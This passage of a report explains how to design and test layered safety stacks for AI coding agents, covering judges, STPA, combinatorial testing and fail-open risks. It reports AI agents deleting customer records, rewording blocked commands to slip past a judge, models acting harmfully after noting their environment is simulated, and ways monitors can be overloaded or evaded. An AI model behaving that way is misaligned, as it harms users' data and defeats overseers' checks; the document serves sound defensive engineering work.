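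If similar incidents stop, the companies will have trouble telling which change was responsible. OpenAI is changing its network controls, sandboxes, monitoring, training and emergency procedures at about the same time, and Anthropic has also changed several layers. Newer models also behave differently. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

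No company has run the same agents in the same environment with and without the missing guards, and doing so on the real internet would endanger other people. A simulation avoids that danger but changes what the test measures. In Anthropic's simulation, the two newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated. That was true, so the results cannot show what the models would do after writing the same thing on a real network.

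## How to add a safety layer to an AI system

A team that adds a safety layer can simulate the system with and without it and compare the results. Suppose a software company runs a coding agent with four safety layers: the model's safety training, a filter that blocks commands matching certain rules, a judge that reads the commands the filter allows, and a person who approves or refuses the commands the judge allows. The agent has still deleted customer records twice, so the team wants to add a second judge between the first judge and the person.

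### What to write down before building

The team should begin by answering five questions in writing.

| Question | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| Which harm should the layer stop? | Commands that delete or expose customer records |
| What does it read? | The user's request and the agent's command |
| What does it share with existing layers? | It uses the same model and server as the existing judge |
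| How could it cause harm? | It could block a command that repairs the database |
| Whose behaviour might it change? | The person's, the developers' and the agent's |

Naming a specific harm makes the judge testable, because the team can collect commands that delete or expose records and count how many the judge catches. A shared model and server are a warning sign, because judges tend to miss the same actions, as Yang found, and one outage would disable both layers. Layers that look unrelated can also share a weakness. In *Layered Security*, Johnston (2010) imagines a guard who takes a bribe to cut a building's power, which disables all its electronic layers.

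The new judge may also change what people do. The person may approve commands more quickly after learning that two judges have checked them, and developers may look for ways around a judge that interrupts them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about 48% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had already written rules broad enough to let almost any command run without their approval.

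The agent may also react by rewording a blocked command and trying again. If the judge has an independent 10% chance of missing each version, three attempts give the agent a 27% chance of getting at least one through. Claude Code therefore goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Looking for unsafe interactions with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding harmful interactions, preferably before anyone builds the system. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps. First, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. Second, they draw the system as a set of controllers, showing what each one controls and what information it gets back. Third, they identify how each control action could be unsafe. Fourth, they look for what could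 cause those unsafe actions.

In the coding example, one link runs from the new judge to the agent. The control action on that link is a block, which stops a command and freezes the agent's access to the database until someone lifts the freeze. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a control action can be unsafe.

| Way of being unsafe | Example for the new judge |
|---|---|
| The controller does not provide it | The judge allows a script that deletes records, because the command shows only the script's name |
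| The controller provides it in the wrong situation | The judge blocks a command that would undo a failed database change |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The judge answers after 30 seconds, when the deletion is half finished |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The freeze ends before anyone reads the alert, or still applies when the agent has to restore a backup |

They write each unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the type of error, the control action, the situation and the hazard. For the failed database change, they write "the new judge provides a block while the agent is undoing a failed change, which leaves customer records damaged". They need to include the situation because the same block would be right in other situations.

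A 2012 aircraft accident in Moscow shows how a safeguard can act in the wrong situation. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the ground, and software keeps pilots from using them in the air. After a soft landing in a crosswind, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the software kept the reversers from deploying. The pilots expected them to work and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit an embankment.

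The last step is to work out why the judge might block the repair. The judge may see only one command at a time, and so mistake a command that removes half-finished changes for one that deletes data. The team could show the judge a record of the failed change, but would have to ensure that the agent cannot forge it. The team should address the hazard even if the person could override the judge, because Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to assume the worst case, in which the other safeguard does not help.

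They also claim that STPA finds everything older methods find and more, at lower cost, but they are advocates of the method. Its use on advanced AI is recent, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied it to an AI tool whose controllers included a validator, a voting system, a check on exports and an on-call engineer. One hazard it identified was a report being emailed while validation errors are unresolved. STPA gives no probabilities, so the team has to test how often the new judge would block a repair.

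### Testing with and without the layer

The team should mainly compare the existing stack with the same stack plus the new judge. It should repeat the comparison with the rule filter removed, then with the existing judge removed, then with the person removed, which makes eight versions of the system. It should run these tests in a sealed simulation, since the 2026 incidents happened while most guards were off. The company uses another developer's model and cannot remove its safety training, so that layer stays on throughout.

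The team should record each layer's verdict on each command, because only individual records show which dangerous commands the layers missed together. Anthropic tested human approval in this way. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. It gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks actions.

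| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 commands and the testers missed 910. Of all the commands, 110 (10.4%) got past both, slightly more than the 100 or so expected if their errors were independent. Adding the classifier would stop 800 of the commands that the testers missed, while adding the testers would stop only six of those that the classifier missed. The table cannot show whether people take less care when they know a classifier has checked a command, because the testers worked without one.

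These are a developer's figures for its own product, on commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%). A secondhand summary is weak evidence, but the gap between the two sets of results is a good reason for teams to test a judge on their own commands.

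The team needs a similar table for harmless commands. Suppose each judge wrongly blocks 20 out of 1,000. If both judges block 15 of the same commands, the new judge adds 5 false alarms, but if they block none of the same commands, it adds 20.

Test commands should contain only what the judge will see in real use. When Yang showed a DeepSeek judge human-written descriptions of the cloud computing actions, its misses fell from seven to none, because the descriptions often named the threat. The team should also log which model version answers each request. In Yang's test of the Opus judge, a version other than the one requested answered 50 of 112 batches, and only the log showed the change in 36 of them.

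### How many combinations to test

Each layer can be on or off, so *n* layers have 2ⁿ combinations. The four removable layers in the example have 16, and ten layers would have 1,024.

If the layers only give verdicts, the team can avoid most of this work. It can run each guard once on the same recorded commands and calculate which ones any combination would have stopped, as Yang did. This shows which commands two judges both miss. The team still needs live sessions to learn how the agent reacts to a block and whether the person becomes less careful.

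A fractional design reduces the number of live combinations by testing a chosen subset. With four layers, the team could test only the eight combinations in which an even number of layers are on: none, any two, or all four. Each layer is then on in half of the combinations, so the team can still estimate its average effect.

Testing only those eight combinations leaves the team unable to tell some interactions apart. Whenever the new judge and the rule filter are both on or both off, the existing judge and the person are also either both on or both off, so the team cannot tell which pair caused an apparent interaction. The subset also includes the full new stack but leaves out the existing one, which has three removable layers on. The eight versions described earlier include both stacks, so they suit a decision about one new layer. Fractional designs are more useful for screening many layers,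 followed by a direct test of the final choice.

### How many sessions to run

To measure an interaction between the new judge and the rule filter, the team needs four cells: neither layer, each one alone, and both. Suppose about 35% of sessions end in harm in every cell, as in parts of the simulated nuclear control room. The difference of differences combines four percentages, so with *n* sessions per cell its variance is 4p(1−p)/n. For an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size *d* at the 5% significance level, the team needs

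n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4p(1−p) ÷ d².

With p = 0.35 and d = 0.15, this is 7.84 × 0.91 ÷ 0.0225, or about 320 sessions per cell and 1,280 in all. Detecting a 15-point effect of the new judge by itself would take about 160 sessions with it and 160 without it, or 320 in all, a quarter as many.

| Sessions ending in harm | Interaction to detect | Sessions per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 30 points | about 80 |
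| 35% | 15 points | about 320 |
| 35% | 5 points | about 2,850 |
| 5% | 2 points | about 3,700 |

With about 72 sessions per cell, the control-room experiment could reliably detect only interactions of about 31 points or more at this rate of harm. Most teams will therefore be able to rule out only large interactions. Starting every cell with the same tasks reduces the noise somewhat.

A team can sometimes test more combinations without running more sessions. If it spreads 1,280 sessions over all 16 combinations, with 80 in each, it can estimate the average interaction of any two layers as precisely as before. But the average can hide an interaction that occurs only when, for example, the person is absent.

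### Design choices and what they cost

Another judge is easy to build, but in Yang's tests two judges were equivalent to only about 1.3 independent layers. A different kind of layer could limit what the agent can reach, for example by giving it a copy of the database instead of the live one. That would take more engineering, and the agent could no longer repair the live database when something goes wrong.

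If the team still prefers a judge, it can at least give the new one different information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands, so neither the agent's arguments for a bad action nor hostile instructions in a file reach it. However, the classifier sometimes cannot tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as a job number, or invented it. Judges with different information may also still miss the same commands, so the team would have to measure whether they do.

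The team must also decide whether one judge can block a command alone or both must agree. Anthropic's classifier has two stages and blocks an action only if both flag it. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, but it raised misses from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%. Adding a judge that can overrule the existing one can therefore make a stack less safe, although users may be less likely to switch off a stack that interrupts them less.

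The order of the layers determines which commands each one checks. A rule filter at the front is fast, but any command it approves outright never reaches the judges. Auto mode therefore sets aside users' broadest approval rules. The team could also let the new judge approve routine commands so that the person gets fewer requests. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. However, the person would never see a dangerous command that the judge approved by mistake.

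If the new judge crashes, the system can let commands through (fail open) or block them (fail closed). Microsoft's *Content filtering* described a service that, in 2024, let requests through unfiltered if the filter was down or too slow, with an error message for the customer's software to check. Random faults do little damage when a system fails open. If a judge misses 10% of dangerous commands and is down 1% of the time, 10.9% get through instead of 10%. But an attacker who could overload the judge would get every command past it. Failing closed prevents this, but an outage then stops all work, including repairs. A compromise is to let the agent keep reading files while commands that delete records wait for the person, who may then face a flood of requests.

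Rewarding the agent for avoiding blocks in later training could hide misbehaviour instead of reducing it, as training on written reasoning can. Keeping the verdicts out of training avoids that risk, but the team loses an easy way to improve the agent's behaviour. The team could train on the existing judge's verdicts and use the new judge only for monitoring, but this may not help much, because the agent could learn to exploit weaknesses that both judges share.

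A staged release limits the damage from a bad judge. The new judge could start by labelling commands without blocking them, an option that Microsoft offered approved customers. It could then block commands for a tenth of the developers, and later for everyone. Choosing the tenth at random would let the team compare them fairly with the rest. However, most developers would go without the protection for longer.

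### When to remove a layer

A team that only adds layers will keep some that no longer help. To avoid this, it can decide in advance to repeat the removal tests every six months and after every change of model, and to remove a layer if the harm it prevents in the full stack no longer exceeds the harm it causes. This is the same condition as for adding a layer, except that the team now has records from which to estimate both harms.

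Layers should be removed one at a time. Suppose two judges catch the same 90 of 100 dangerous commands. Each appears useless when tested by removing it, because the other still catches all 90. Removing both would let all 90 reach the person.

A layer may also do a job that nobody wrote down, like the crust inside Washington's water pipes. Anthropic's figures suggest that human approval adds little to the classifier on clearly dangerous commands, but the person approving commands may notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, or take over when the classifier is down. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A team may discover such jobs by switching a layer off for a small random share of sessions, while keeping it ready to switch back on.

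### How strong the support is

| Recommendation | Best support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a layer that works differently | Experiment: Yang | No attacker adapted to the guards |
| Test the whole stack as well as each layer | Experiment: Yang, and Alotaibi and Ahmed | Authored test cases, or models from 2023 |
| Test both orders when training defences into a model | Experiment: Meng and colleagues | Small models, with one training run per pair |
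| Limit the number of approval requests | Experiment: Anthropic's testers | The developer's own study of its product |
| Check whether people take less care | Population data: seat belts, helmets and masks | Effects were usually small, and none involved AI |
| Plan for the failure of the layer itself | Accident report: Fukushima Daiichi | The valves may not have been decisive |
| Release in stages | Accident report: CrowdStrike | No comparison with a staged release |
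| Use STPA before building | Accident reports, reinterpreted by its advocates | Little independent comparison with other methods |
| Keep monitored signals out of training | Theory, with some incident reports | No test on otherwise identical models |
| Set a rule for removing layers | Theory alone | No measured results |

### When to add the layer first and test later

Testing a layer before adding it can allow harm that the layer would have prevented. If the team expects the new judge to prevent 0.6 serious incidents a month, a two-month test without it would allow 1.2 incidents that the judge could have stopped. Even if there is a one-in-ten chance that the judge does more harm than good, adding it immediately is the better choice unless a bad judge would cause more than nine times as many incidents as a good one would prevent (0.9 ÷ 0.1).

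WHO's advisers made a similar choice when they dropped the coverage condition for introducing rubella vaccine. Johnston, who warns at length against adding layers, still thinks that several layers can give people time to study an unfamiliar security problem, an expert opinion that is consistent with the arithmetic.

The calculation assumes that any harm stops when the team switches the judge off. That assumption is reasonable for a guard that can only label or block commands, if a person can override it and someone is monitoring for problems. It is less reasonable for a defence trained into the model, a guard that can delete files, or an update that reaches every customer at once. A layer that replaces an existing one also needs testing first, because the team gives up protection it already has.

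The team could therefore let the new judge block commands that delete customer records from the start, and let the person override it. During the tests, the judge would only label other commands. The team should hold off on the freeze on database access until it knows how often the freeze would stop a repair.
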